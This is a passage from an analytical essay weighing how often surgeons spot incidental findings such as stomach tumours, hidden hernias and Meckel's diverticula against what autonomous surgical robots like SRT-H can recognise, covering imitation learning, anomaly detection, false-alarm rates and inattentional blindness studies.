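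The rate can also change within one surgical group. Dowgiałło-Gornowicz, Sztaba and colleagues (2021), in *The Incidence of Gastrointestinal Stromal Tumors in Obese Patients*, cite a team that found GISTs in 0.31 per cent of 2,603 weight-loss patients and then in 1.0 per cent of its next 1,544. The team attributed the rise to paying more attention.

Surgeons seem to find most of the stomach tumours detected in weight-loss surgery patients. Abokhozima, Zidan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Incidental Gastric GISTs During Bariatric Surgeries Change the Primary Plan*, collected data on 213 such patients with gastrointestinal stromal tumours (GISTs) of the stomach. Doctors found ten of the tumours before surgery, surgeons found 155 during it, and pathologists found the other 48 afterwards. The surgeons' share may be too high, because many of the patients came from case reports, and surgeons are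 more likely to write up a tumour they saw while operating than a tiny one a pathologist found later.

In gallbladder removal, pathologists find most of the unexpected cancers. *Safe, selective histopathological examination of gallbladder specimens* (Bastiaenen, Tuijp and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 73 studies covering 232,155 patients. In countries where gallbladder cancer is uncommon, 0.32 per cent of patients had a cancer that nobody had suspected before the operation. In the studies that recorded surgeons' suspicions during the operation, surgeons had suspected only 26.6 per cent of these cancers. At these rates, 10,000 operations would include about 32 unexpected cancers, and surgeons would suspect eight or nine of them during surgery. This estimate is rough because the surgeons' share could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 58 per cent.

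Surgeons did better when they cut open every gallbladder and inspected the lining, recognising about two-thirds of the cancers in two studies from such countries. They do this after removing the organ, so it has little to do with watching the camera image. The inspection could still matter a good deal, because Bastiaenen and colleagues recommend saving money by sending only suspicious gallbladders to the laboratory instead of all of them. A hospital that follows this advice depends on the surgeon to spot the cancer.

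Counts of appendix tumours also come mostly from pathologists. *Appendicular neoplasms and consequences in patients undergoing surgery for suspected acute appendicitis* reports on 1,941 patients who had their appendix removed. Thirty of them (1.5 per cent) had a tumour, and scans had raised no suspicion of cancer in any of the 30. Other estimates range from 0.53 per cent of 154,596 American operations, in *Appendiceal adenocarcinoma found by surgery for acute appendicitis*, to 3.7 per cent of 457 operations at one centre, in *Retrospective analysis of the incidence of appendiceal neoplasm and malignancy*. These tumours can matter, since eight of the 17 patients who had them in the last of these studies needed further surgery. But the totals come from examining the appendix after removal, so they don't show how often a surgeon noticed anything.

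A Meckel's diverticulum is a better example of something a surgeon has to see. This small pouch on the bowel, left over from development in the womb, occurs in 1 to 3 per cent of people (Zanchetta, Inversini and colleagues, 2023, *Meckel's Diverticulum Causing Ileal Volvulus and Peritonitis after a Recent Appendectomy*). Removing the appendix leaves the pouch behind, so the pathologist never examines it. It may also be far from the appendix. *Incidental Meckel's diverticulum during laparoscopic appendectomy* (Gil Quintero, Chacón Santos and Ramírez Carrillo, 2026) describes a 21-year-old man whose pouch was 130 cm up the small bowel from where it joins the large bowel. His surgeons found it because they explored the bowel as well as removing the appendix.

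The highest rates come from groin hernia repair. Dhanani, Olavarria and colleagues (2020), in *Contralateral exploration and repair of occult inguinal hernias*, pooled 13 studies of 5,000 patients having keyhole repair of a hernia on one side. Surgeons found an unsuspected hernia in the other groin in 14.6 per cent of patients, though rates in the individual studies ranged from 7.3 to 50.1 per cent and the studies used different definitions of a hernia. The one robotic study, *Occult contralateral inguinal hernias* by Jarrard, Arroyo and Moore (2018), reviewed 297 consecutive robot-assisted repairs and had a rate of 15.8 per cent, according to Dhanani and colleagues. Surgeons operating through a robot therefore seem to find these hernias about as often as other surgeons do. However, the other groin is a predictable place to look, so a robot's designers could make checking it part of the planned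 operation.

The first premise therefore holds, most clearly in weight-loss surgery, where surgeons see and act on an incidental finding in about one patient in a hundred. It is less certain how much these patients benefit, because series like the one from Doncaster have no comparison group of patients whose surgeons missed the same findings.

### Deciding what to do

The surgeon first has to recognise that something is abnormal. The next step is usually to look further, because one lump may mean there are others. Vasas and colleagues advise checking the whole small bowel after finding a suspected gastrointestinal stromal tumour (GIST) in the stomach, even if the operation would not otherwise involve the bowel. They report that GISTs spread in about 13 per cent of younger adults who have them.

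The surgeon then has to judge whether the finding needs attention now, which depends partly on how far the operation has got. In Doncaster, surgeons noticed a 10 mm growth on a woman's small bowel only after they had divided her stomach to make the pouch for a bypass. They could no longer simply stop, so they finished the bypass, left the growth alone and arranged scans. Six months later she had no symptoms and the growth had not enlarged. If the surgeons had inspected the bowel first, they would have had more options.

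A colleague may need to see the finding before the surgeon does anything irreversible. For example, a weight-loss surgeon who isn't trained to remove a tumour close to the gullet might ask a cancer surgeon to look at the screen. If nobody suitable is available, that is a reason to wait.

After that, the options are to take a biopsy, treat the problem, stop the operation or leave the finding alone. The advice from Vasas and colleagues shows that the right choice varies a good deal between abnormalities.

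| What the surgeon finds | Advice |
|---|---|
| Suspected GIST on the upper or outer part of the stomach | Don't biopsy it. Remove it whole, with a margin of healthy tissue. |
| Suspected GIST too close to the gullet to remove with a safe margin | Don't biopsy it. Stop, arrange a scan and refer the patient to a specialist centre. |
| Cirrhosis | Biopsy the liver early, leaving time to control bleeding. If necessary, switch to an operation that doesn't bypass any bowel. Refer the patient to a liver specialist. |
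| Suspected cancer deposits | Take plenty of tissue for biopsy, then stop. |
| Misplaced pancreas or spleen tissue | Leave it alone and continue as planned. |

The cancer deposits should be biopsied but the GIST should not, because cutting into a GIST can spread tumour cells through the abdomen. A rule such as "sample anything unusual" would therefore harm some patients, so the surgeon needs a fair idea of what the lump is before touching it. Vasas and colleagues acknowledge that opinion on these rare findings rests on weak evidence, much of it expert judgement.

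Finally, the surgeon has to record the finding and tell the patient, which is easy to overlook. The woman with the growth on her bowel needed follow-up scans, which she would not have had if the surgeons had left the growth out of her notes.

### One nodule, worked through

Saurabh (2017), in *Gastrointestinal stromal tumor*, describes a 51-year-old woman with high blood pressure and sleep apnoea who had a sleeve gastrectomy. In this operation, the surgeon staples along the length of the stomach and removes the larger, outer part, leaving a narrow tube. She had no symptoms of a tumour, and endoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the stomach lining with a camera passed down the throat, had shown nothing wrong. During the operation, the surgeon found a 1 cm nodule on the front of her upper stomach and removed it with the rest of the specimen, and it turned out to be a gastrointestinal stromal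 tumour (GIST).

Suppose a surgeon sees a nodule like this before stapling anything. The camera shows how big it is, whether there are others nearby and how close it is to the gullet. Much of what the surgeon needs to know comes from elsewhere:

- **The endoscopy report.** A normal lining makes it more likely that the nodule is growing in the stomach wall, as a GIST does, and less likely that it is an ordinary stomach cancer.
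- **The patient's history.** A lump is more worrying in somebody who has had cancer. The Doncaster patient with cancer deposits had lost a kidney to cancer seven years earlier, and his scans since then had been clear.
- **The patient's condition under anaesthetic.** The anaesthetist can say whether she would tolerate the extra time it takes to inspect the whole small bowel.
- **What she agreed to, and who is available.** Removing a little more stomach than planned is a much smaller step than an operation she has never discussed, which her surgeon may not be trained to do.

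The planned operation also affects the decision. A sleeve removes much of the part of the stomach where GISTs tend to grow, so the surgeon can often take out the tumour without changing the plan. A bypass normally leaves the whole stomach in the body, so the surgeon has to cut out part of it to remove the tumour. Among the patients reviewed by Abokhozima and colleagues, the plan changed for four of the 158 due to have a sleeve and all 52 due to have a bypass.

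If the nodule were right beside the gullet, experts would disagree about what to do. Abokhozima and colleagues recommend removing the whole stomach and joining the gullet to the small bowel. Vasas and colleagues would stop and refer the patient if they couldn't remove the tumour with a safe margin. Stopping seems better unless the patient has discussed the larger operation in advance, because she came in to lose weight and wouldn't expect to lose her whole stomach.

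In Saurabh's case, a machine that could only make a sleeve might have removed the nodule by luck, and the pathologist could then have identified it. The main danger would have been stapling through the tumour or too close to it. A machine performing a bypass would have been more likely to leave the tumour behind. The value of noticing a 1 cm nodule therefore depends heavily on the operation.

### Harmless findings and needless surgery

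Finding more abnormalities does not always help the patient. Chojniak (2015), in *Incidentalomas*, defines overdiagnosis as diagnosing a disease that would never have caused the patient symptoms or death, and argues that most incidental findings on scans fit this definition. Overdiagnosis can also happen in the operating room, where the surgeon can act on a finding immediately.

Small GISTs are a possible example. Dowgiałło-Gornowicz and colleagues sent every stomach specimen from 1,564 sleeve operations to a pathologist and found GISTs in five patients, none larger than 7 mm and all in the lowest risk category. Some might never have caused trouble, but the team cites estimates that 10 to 30 per cent of GISTs can turn malignant whatever their size, and European guidelines that recommend removing even the low-risk ones. Removing one during a sleeve operation usually does the patient little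 extra harm. Cutting out an extra piece of stomach during a bypass is harder to justify for a tumour of a few millimetres.

The clearest evidence of needless surgery comes from hernia repair. Dhanani and colleagues modelled outcomes for 1,000 patients who came for repair of a groin hernia on one side. If surgeons explored the other groin in all of them, they would find about 150 hidden hernias. Repairing all 150 would cause complications in 15 patients and give 105 a repair they didn't need. If surgeons left the hernias alone, 45 patients would need a second operation later. Most of the complications in the underlying studies were minor, such as bruising or a collection of fluid, but 2.4 per cent of patients in two studies had lasting pain. Dhanani and colleagues concluded that surgeons should not routinely repair these hernias.

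The estimate of 105 needless repairs is uncertain. It relies mainly on a trial of 37 patients, in which 29 per cent of those with an untreated hidden hernia needed a repair within an average of eight months. More of them might have needed one later, which would make fewer of the immediate repairs needless. But in another study of patients whose other groin showed only the beginnings of a hernia, 21 per cent developed a hernia with symptoms, after more than seven years on average. *Update of the international HerniaSurge guidelines for groin hernia management* still describes the balance of benefit and harm as unclear.

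Surgeons disagree about Meckel's diverticulum as well. *Does an Incidental Meckel's Diverticulum Warrant Resection?* (Rahmat, Sangle and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies. Twelve recommended removing a pouch found by chance, four recommended leaving it, and ten recommended removal only for patients with risk factors. Gil Quintero and colleagues took the last approach. They removed the young man's pouch because the case met three of their four criteria: he was under 50, he was male, and the pouch was longer than 2 cm, which was the only one of the three that the camera could show.

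Leaving a pouch in place can also cause harm. Zanchetta and colleagues treated a 50-year-old patient whose bowel had twisted because of a Meckel's diverticulum, causing peritonitis, a dangerous inflammation of the lining of the abdomen. Surgeons at another hospital had removed the patient's appendix two weeks earlier. One case doesn't justify removing every pouch, but it illustrates the risk a surgeon weighs against those of cutting and stapling a healthy bowel.

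These disputes complicate the argument for the surgeon's judgement but do not refute it. Based on the hernia figures, a surgeon who found and repaired every hidden hernia could do more harm than one who never looked. Noticing an unexpected finding is therefore useful only if the surgeon can also decide to leave it untreated.

### Fewer surprises through better tests

If doctors found these problems before the operation, they could discuss them while the patient was awake, and the surgeon would have less to discover. This already happens in weight-loss surgery. *How preoperative upper gastrointestinal investigations affect the management of bariatric patients* reports that doctors changed the planned operation for 16 of 897 patients, 14 because of tests beforehand and two because of technical difficulties during surgery.

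The benefit of more testing is hard to estimate. In *Preoperative Upper-GI Endoscopy Prior to Bariatric Surgery*, endoscopy changed the final choice of operation for only 1.6 per cent of patients. *Routine endoscopy prior to bariatric surgery* reports 18.8 per cent, but more than half of those changes were hiatus hernia repairs done during the planned sleeve operation. The two figures therefore differ partly because of what each paper counts as a change.

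Tests also produce false alarms and unexpected findings. In the study with the lower figure, endoscopy suggested a hiatus hernia in 207 patients, but surgeons found one that mattered in only 96. In *The hidden burden*, 131 candidates for weight-loss surgery had CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, which showed a total of 64 incidental lesions in 29 of them. Scanning everyone therefore moves some decisions about unexpected findings from the operating room to the clinic, where someone has to decide which lesions to investigate.

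Tests before surgery will still miss some findings. Eight of the 19 Doncaster patients with large hernias had an earlier endoscopy that missed the hernia. All 1,564 patients studied by Dowgiałło-Gornowicz and colleagues had a normal endoscopy before surgery, including the five with GISTs. Endoscopy shows the inner lining of the stomach, but these tumours often grow on the outside. The first person who could see them there is whoever is watching the screen during the operation.

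## What autonomous surgical robots can do and recognise

An autonomous robot uses video to guide its instruments, and a tumour on the outside of the stomach would appear in that video just as it would on a surgeon's screen. According to the second premise, the robot would still not recognise the tumour or judge how much it mattered. Whether the premise is right depends on what the robot's software has learned to do with the video.

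SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) is a good robot to start with because its builders have published a lot about how it learned. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) had it carry out part of a gallbladder removal, the operation in which the Colombo surgeons came across their patient's nodules.

### How SRT-H works

SRT-H uses a research version of the da Vinci, with software in place of the surgeon at the console. The software has two parts, called policies, which take in current sensor data and output what the robot should do next. The high-level policy issues short instructions in English, and the low-level policy turns them into movement.

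*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, explains the cycle. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest frames from the endoscope, the robot's main camera, and produces:

1. the next step of the operation, such as placing the second clip on the left tube
2. a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct its position
3. a correction, chosen from 18 kinds of movement, such as moving the right arm to the right.

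The low-level policy receives the step if the flag is "no" and the correction if it is "yes". It combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the instruments, then generates roughly the next two seconds of movement.

Suppose the robot is about to clip the duct, but the jaws of the clip applier are around both the duct and the artery. The researchers' web page for *SRT-H* (2025) has a video of this mistake. The high-level policy should set the flag to "yes" and choose a correction, perhaps to move the right arm slightly to the left. The low-level policy then makes that movement. Three seconds later, if only the duct is between the jaws, the flag returns to "no" and the robot places the clip.

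Because the two policies communicate in words, a person can also give instructions. The Portuguese news site Observador (2025) reports in *Estudo. Robô realiza a primeira cirurgia realista sem ajuda humana* that SRT-H responds to spoken commands, such as an order to move the left arm a little to the left.

Both policies learned by imitation, meaning that training adjusted them until their outputs matched what people had done in similar situations. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consist of more than 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all. Two non-clinical research assistants trained by a surgical resident gave the demonstrations, and one of them worked on 31 of the 34 organs. Observador incorrectly says the robot learned from videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons. To use each organ many times, the assistants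 practised with clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors short of closing. Only the last demonstration of each step used a working clip or made a real cut.

About 5,000 of the demonstrations started with an error, such as a missed grasp or a badly aligned instrument, and showed how to recover. The researchers set the correction flag to "yes" for these and "no" for the rest, so the high-level policy learned when to correct as well as how.

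Recovering from mistakes matters because small chances of failure add up over a long sequence. If each of 17 steps succeeded 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all of them in 0.97¹⁷, or about 60 per cent, of operations. If it could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, that figure would rise to about 98 per cent. Retrying only works for mistakes the robot can undo, such as a missed grasp, and not for a cut through the wrong duct.

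### The test on eight gallbladders

Kim and colleagues tested the clipping and cutting phase. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, then places three clips on the left tube and cuts between them, returning to its starting position after each clip and after the cut. It repeats the clipping and cutting on the right tube, for a total of 17 steps.

SRT-H completed the whole phase on all eight gallbladders, none of which it had trained on, and nobody had to intervene, though people loaded the clips and changed the instruments, as a nurse would in a normal operation. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the robot made mistakes and corrected them itself. The high-level policy was 97 per cent accurate in predicting the next step and 95 per cent accurate in predicting whether a correction was needed, but only 70 per cent accurate in choosing the right correction. A wrong choice is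 often harmless because the policy chooses again three seconds later.

The robot was nearly 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother. The comparison involved only one surgeon, and neither the surgeon nor the robot clipped or cut anything, so that both could work on the same organs. Axel Krieger, the Johns Hopkins engineer whose group built the robot, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran it slowly so that people could step in.

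Eight successes are also too few to establish a low failure rate. A robot that failed in three operations out of ten would have nearly a 6 per cent chance of completing eight in a row successfully (0.7⁸). The failure rate needs to be far lower than three in ten for an operation in which one wrong cut can injure a patient for life.

The conditions were also much easier than in a patient. SRT-H did only the middle part of the operation, although some reports say that it removed gallbladders. To prepare organs for the training data, people first cleared the tissue around the duct and the artery until they had the critical view of safety, so they had already done much of the work of identifying the anatomy. One robotic arm held the organ still, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp kept bile from leaking. An organ outside the body also has no circulation and doesn't move with breathing.

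Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10 per cent of the organs from the training data because the anatomy was abnormal. In some, the artery crossed the duct, and in others the artery branched. If the researchers chose the eight test organs in the same way, SRT-H was never tested on the variations that make this phase dangerous. Its instructions also refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube", which are typically the duct and the artery. A robot can follow such instructions without distinguishing the duct from the artery, as long as both are in their usual places.

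Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot still performed flawlessly when the researchers moved its starting position and added a blood-like dye. The dye test is evidence that a change of colour doesn't disrupt the robot's performance. Real bleeding is harder to deal with because it continues, hides the tissue underneath and has to be stopped. In remarks that Observador took from a Johns Hopkins press release, Krieger compared the training to teaching the robot to drive on any road in any condition, but these tests covered a much narrower range of conditions.

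### When the anatomy changes

A later experiment from Krieger's laboratory did include abnormal anatomy. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots could learn partly from ordinary surgical videos, which are plentiful but don't record how the instruments moved. They estimated the movements from the images and combined these estimates with demonstrations on artificial organs. Three kinds of policy then attempted one cut on an already clipped tube, 20 times in each setting. A person stopped any attempt that seemed likely to damage tissue, and it counted as a failure.

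The best policy succeeded 17 times out of 20 on an artificial gallbladder and 14 times on normal animal tissue. On abnormal tissue, where the duct and artery had swapped places or people had not fully cleared them, the top score was 10 out of 20. These figures shouldn't be compared directly with SRT-H's perfect score, because SRT-H had thousands of exact demonstrations on real organs. But even the best policies failed in half of their attempts on abnormal tissue, and their task was much shorter than SRT-H's.

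In the same study, a policy learned to pick up a needle from 500 demonstrations on a practice pad. It succeeded 17 times out of 20 on the pad but only once out of 20 on pig liver and gallbladder. Doubling the number of pad demonstrations raised its score on the pad to 19 and reduced its score on the pig tissue to zero. Adding 500 surgical videos instead kept the pad score at 17 and raised the tissue score to 10, which suggests that more varied training data helped the policy work on real tissue.

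### Robots in live animals

In 2022, an earlier machine from Krieger's group, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), stitched together a living pig's bowel by keyhole surgery. STAR worked quite differently from SRT-H. A special camera combined the near-infrared signal from markers on the tissue with a three-dimensional image, and the software used both to plan the stitches. Rules written by engineers determined when it moved from one stage to the next. According to Observador, STAR operated in a highly controlled environment and followed a strict plan fixed in advance.

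The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* reports that in early demonstrations, supervised robots joining soft tissue matched or surpassed experts in precision and consistency. This is good evidence about the robots' stitching, which is a large part of what a patient needs from this operation, but it doesn't show whether a robot would have spotted a growth further along the bowel.

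Yee and colleagues tested a learned policy on living rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits, then tried the policy on four others. In three of these, it grasped and lifted the appendix, brought up the second instrument and cut with an electric current, all without the surgeon touching the instruments. This took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act, and people finished the operation by hand. All four survived the week of follow-up.

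Besides supervising, the surgeon placed the instruments at the start and chose each phase with a key press. The rabbits presumably had healthy appendixes, whereas surgeons usually remove a human appendix because it is inflamed. An inflamed appendix may be swollen, fragile or stuck to the bowel.

| Robot or study | Task and tissue | Result | What people did | Missing from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
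| STAR, 2022 | Stitching bowel in a live pig | Completed the stitching | Marked the tissue, fixed the plan | Unmarked tissue, changes of plan |
| SRT-H, 2025 | Clipping and cutting on pig gallbladders outside the body | 8 of 8 | Cleared the tissue, loaded clips, changed instruments | Bleeding, breathing, inflammation and probably abnormal anatomy |
| Yee and colleagues, 2026 | Removing the appendix in live rabbits | 3 of 4 | Placed the instruments, chose each phase, finished the fourth operation | Probably any disease of the appendix |
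| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | One cut on gallbladders outside the body | At best 14 of 20 on normal tissue and 10 of 20 on abnormal tissue | Placed the clips, stopped unsafe attempts | Bleeding, longer sequences of steps |

### Why SRT-H cannot report a tumour

SRT-H's high-level policy can issue at most 35 different instructions, 17 for steps and 18 for corrections. None of them means "stop, there is something on the liver". If the Colombo nodules appeared in the image, the policy would still output one of the 35.

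The mathematics of a typical classifier shows why. The network gives each option i a score, zᵢ, and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the options are "clip the left tube", "cut the left tube" and "return to the start", with scores of 4, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 94, 5 and 2 per cent (rounding takes the total slightly over 100). The probabilities of the listed options always add up to 100 per cent, so even an image unrelated to surgery would produce one of these instructions.

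The nodules might not even change the scores. Training rewards a policy for moving as the demonstrators moved, and a demonstrator clipping a duct makes the same movement whether or not there are nodules elsewhere on the liver. The policy can therefore ignore the nodules and still imitate the demonstrators correctly. The recovery demonstrations don't help, since they all concern misplaced instruments. Krieger told Science Friday that his team had to predict how the robot might go wrong and add those mistakes to the data by hand, but nobody can do that for an unexpected finding.

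Engineers could add an instruction such as "stop and call the surgeon", but the policy would then need examples of when to use it. Hospitals could collect enough video of fairly common abnormalities, such as cirrhosis or a hidden hernia. Collecting enough of bile duct adenomas would be much harder, and collecting examples of each of the many even rarer findings would be impractical. The alternative is software that detects when an image is unusual without identifying what it shows.

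### Detecting unfamiliar images

The phase predictor's failure in the rabbit experiment shows why such a check would be useful. The predictor output only the phase and two timing estimates, and the phase could only move forward. When Yee and colleagues tried it on rabbit cadavers with a camera setup that differed from its training data, it typically jumped to the final phase within about 10 seconds and stayed there. In the live animals, it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 per cent of the time. The robot's movements depend on the phase, so a wrong phase is harmful. In simulation, the robot got as far as closing its jaws on the right tissue in 81 per cent of attempts when given the true phase, and in 25 per cent when it relied on the predictor.

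The robot could detect some unfamiliar images from the probabilities that the policy already produces, by stopping whenever the most likely instruction has a probability below, say, 80 per cent. But the softmax function that produces these probabilities only compares the instructions with one another. It doesn't measure whether the image resembles the training data, so the policy can give a very high probability to a wrong instruction on an image unlike any it was trained on.

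Engineers can also train several versions of a policy and stop the robot when their outputs conflict. Another option is to hand over control gradually. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, describes STAR as blending the surgeon's control with the robot's according to the system's level of certainty.

These methods should help when the robot is uncertain how to do its task, for example because scar tissue hides the duct. They would probably have missed the Colombo nodules, because the duct was clearly visible and several well-trained policies could all have produced the same correct plan for clipping it.

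A different approach is to measure how far the image is from the training images. The software reduces each image to a set of numbers, called features, and works out how unusual they are. With a single feature, the calculation is:

d = |x − μ| / σ

Here x is the feature's value in the new image, and μ and σ are its average and standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies) in the training images. Real systems use hundreds of features and account for correlations between them, but one feature is enough to show the difficulty.

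Suppose a robot monitors the average brightness of the camera picture, which has a mean of μ = 80 and a standard deviation of σ = 5, and stops if the brightness is more than 3 standard deviations from the mean (d > 3). Smoke that raises the average brightness to 110 gives d = 6, so the robot stops. A pale nodule with a brightness of 180, filling 1 per cent of a picture of otherwise normal liver, raises the average only from 80 to 81. This gives d = 0.2, so the robot continues.

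One remedy is to check small patches of the image separately. Patches vary more than whole images, so σ might be 20. A patch filled by the nodule would have d = 5, well over the limit. A shiny clip, a reflection from wet tissue or a lump of pale fat might also exceed the limit. Better features can distinguish many of these from a nodule, but some false alarms will remain.

Even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. If the software checks one image a second during an hour-long operation and gives a false alarm on one normal image in a thousand, it will raise 3.6 false alarms per operation, or 3,600 in 1,000 operations. In the Doncaster weight-loss series, surgeons acted on an incidental finding in about eight patients per 1,000. Software that caught all eight would raise around 450 false alarms for each one. Requiring an abnormality to persist for several seconds would remove many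 of these false alarms, but the software might then miss a nodule that the camera shows only briefly.

Yee and colleagues' robot had safety checks that avoid this problem because they measure the robot instead of the patient. It would stop if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point, and the largest deviation while the policy was in control was 0.84 mm. It also had to pass five tests before switching on the current, one of which checked that the cutting instrument's jaw was closed. Such checks are precise and seldom ambiguous, but a robot could pass all of them while cutting the wrong structure.

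### Adding a separate recognition model

Engineers could use one model to move the instruments and a second to recognise abnormalities in the same video. They could train the second model on labelled pictures of liver nodules, stomach tumours and other findings. If it detected an abnormality, it could halt the robot at the next safe moment and mark the place on the surgeon's screen. The halt would need careful design, because waiting between two clips is usually harmless but stopping with an artery half cut could harm the patient.

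The endoscope would also have to move to show the rest of the abdomen. During SRT-H's training demonstrations, it stayed in one position, aimed at the gallbladder and its two tubes. Engineers could add a sweep of the abdomen at the start, which is roughly what a careful surgeon does.

Software can already follow the course of a whole operation. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026) describes a system that guided the view throughout complete soft-tissue operations in live trials. Its network recognises the phase and step, identifies what the instruments are doing and outlines the objects in the scene. The view was better and the workload lower than with human assistance. This is evidence that continuous recognition is practical, but not that it extends to unexpected events, because the network was designed to follow the planned operation.

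Vision-language models may be better at recognising unexpected findings. They train on large collections of images and text and answer in ordinary sentences, so they aren't limited to 35 instructions. Such a model can in principle describe whitish nodules on the liver as possible metastases, even if nobody made "nodule" one of its options. It may also have learned what metastases are from medical text, which SRT-H was not trained on.

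*Vision-language models for automated video analysis and documentation in laparoscopic surgery* gives a rough idea of how well general-purpose models analyse surgical video. It compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 gallbladder removals and 15 appendix removals, using one frame per second. The models had to find clips, gauze, retrieval bags and bleeding, name the type of operation, grade the appendicitis and write a report. Both reliably detected surgical tools and identified the operation, but were weaker at grading disease.

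Grading disease is the closest of these tasks to clinical judgement, so the result supports the second premise, but only weakly. The researchers tested the models between June and September 2024, and both are now several generations old. None of the tasks involved a finding unrelated to the operation, and a model that graded an inflamed appendix badly might still notice a large lump on the liver.

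Work from 2026 suggests that generalising is still difficult for surgical models. In *SurgXBench*, a benchmark for vision-language models in surgery, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that most machine-learning models for recognising instruments and actions rely on small datasets and struggle to generalise. Kiyasseh (2026) similarly writes in *A vision-language model and platform for temporally mapping surgery from video* that current models capture only a few aspects of what surgeons do, and within single procedures. He works for the company behind Halsted, a model meant to overcome this, so he has an interest in pointing out the gap. Both papers are mainly about recognising the surgeon's actions, and a model could excel at that without having been tested on incidental findings.

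A fair test would mix video from operations in which surgeons or pathologists later confirmed something unexpected with video from a much larger number of normal operations. It would have to count false alarms as well as missed findings, because a model that described every pale spot as a possible metastasis would otherwise score very well.

### The case for the software

The best argument against the second premise is that computers are well suited to noticing things in images. A surgeon looks at one part of the screen at a time, usually where the instruments are, while software can process every part of every frame. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Yee and colleagues' policy typically took 23.5 milliseconds per step on one graphics card, or about 40 images a second, so a recognition model of similar size could keep up with ordinary video.

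Software also doesn't get tired, so it would run the same way in the last operation of the day as in the first. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery*, a 2026 review, points out that results still depend heavily on the surgeon's thinking and coordination, which stress or fatigue may affect. If the software missed a type of nodule, engineers could retrain it with more examples and send the update to every hospital that used it, although they would need to check that the new version hadn't become worse at something else.

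A machine may also have information that the surgeon lacks. STAR's camera picked up near-infrared light, which people can't see, and SRT-H's instruments carried their own cameras. Krieger's group is working on combining preoperative scans with live video so that a robot can identify where a tumour ends. He argues that surgeons find it very hard to match the two in their heads.

This argument has practical limits. Engineers often shrink "the whole image" before feeding it to the network, to save computing time. Yee and colleagues' policy used frames 320 pixels wide. If the picture covers 10 cm of tissue, a 3 mm nodule is about 10 pixels across at that size, compared with nearly 60 in a high-definition image 1,920 pixels wide. A policy can guide a grasper with the smaller picture, but a recognition model would probably need the larger one. Consistency can also be a disadvantage, because software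 that misses one kind of nodule will miss it in every hospital, whereas different surgeons tend to make different mistakes.

The second premise requires the machine to judge a nodule's significance as well as recognise it. Surgeons should biopsy some growths and not others, so an alarm that only flagged a growth as abnormal would leave the difficult decision to somebody else. A vision-language model could read the patient's notes and suggest an answer, but none of the experiments described here tested that.

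The premise is therefore correct about robots such as SRT-H, whose designers gave them no way to respond to anything outside the task. It is much less certain for every automated system, because adding a recognition model is ordinary engineering and the models are improving quickly. The surgeon's advantage looks stronger in weighing a finding than in noticing one, though this is partly because so few people have tested machines on weighing findings. To notice findings well enough, the software only has to miss fewer nodules than a surgeon who is concentrating on the duct, without raising so many false alarms that people switch it off.

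## Whether surgeons notice what they are not looking for

It is hard to tell from real operations how many nodules a surgeon misses while concentrating on the duct, because nobody can count the tumours that everyone in the room overlooked unless they cause trouble later. The rates from weight-loss and hernia surgery show how often surgeons noticed an abnormality, but not what share of the visible abnormalities they caught. To measure that share, researchers have to put something unexpected in plain view and see who notices it. Their experiments test the third premise, that a surgeon working with an automated system will recognise what the system does not.

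### Inattentional blindness

In the best-known experiment on this, people watched a video of a ball game and counted the passes between players in white shirts. A person in a gorilla suit walked through the scene, and about half the viewers did not notice. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible, unexpected object while attending to another task.

Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers that looked for the same effect in surgeons, radiologists, anaesthetists, nurses and students. They set three conditions for a valid test:

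1. The object must be entirely unexpected. If there are several surprises, only the first one a person notices counts, because anyone who has spotted one may start looking for others.
2. People must be able to do their main task without noticing the object.
3. The researchers must measure noticing directly, by asking people whether they saw the object or by recording an action that leaves no doubt. Tracking their eyes isn't enough, because people can look straight at something and not notice it.

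A researcher could test whether surgeons notice what they are not looking for by asking them to clip a duct on a simulator, putting a single nodule on the liver, and asking afterwards whether they saw it. If the researcher told them beforehand to report anything abnormal, they would deliberately keep some attention free for surprises, and the study would test divided attention instead.

The kind of lapse that left a tumour undiagnosed may matter for prevention, even though it makes no difference to the patient. Tests of memory and attention predict fairly well how people perform when they divide their attention, but according to Hults and colleagues, a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little evidence that such tests predict who will notice an unexpected object. Noticing such objects may not be an ability at all, in which case a hospital could not solve the problem by choosing its most attentive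 surgeons.

### Experiments with surgeons

Dixon and colleagues (2013) asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target in a cadaver model. Seventeen had an ordinary camera view. The other 15 used augmented reality, in which a computer drew the outlines of hidden structures, such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves, over the picture. The model contained two surprises, a loose screw and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus, where an instrument could injure it.

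The overlay helped people steer more accurately, but only one of the 15 who used it noticed either surprise, compared with 12 of the 17 who had the ordinary view. If the overlay had no effect on noticing, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 experiments.

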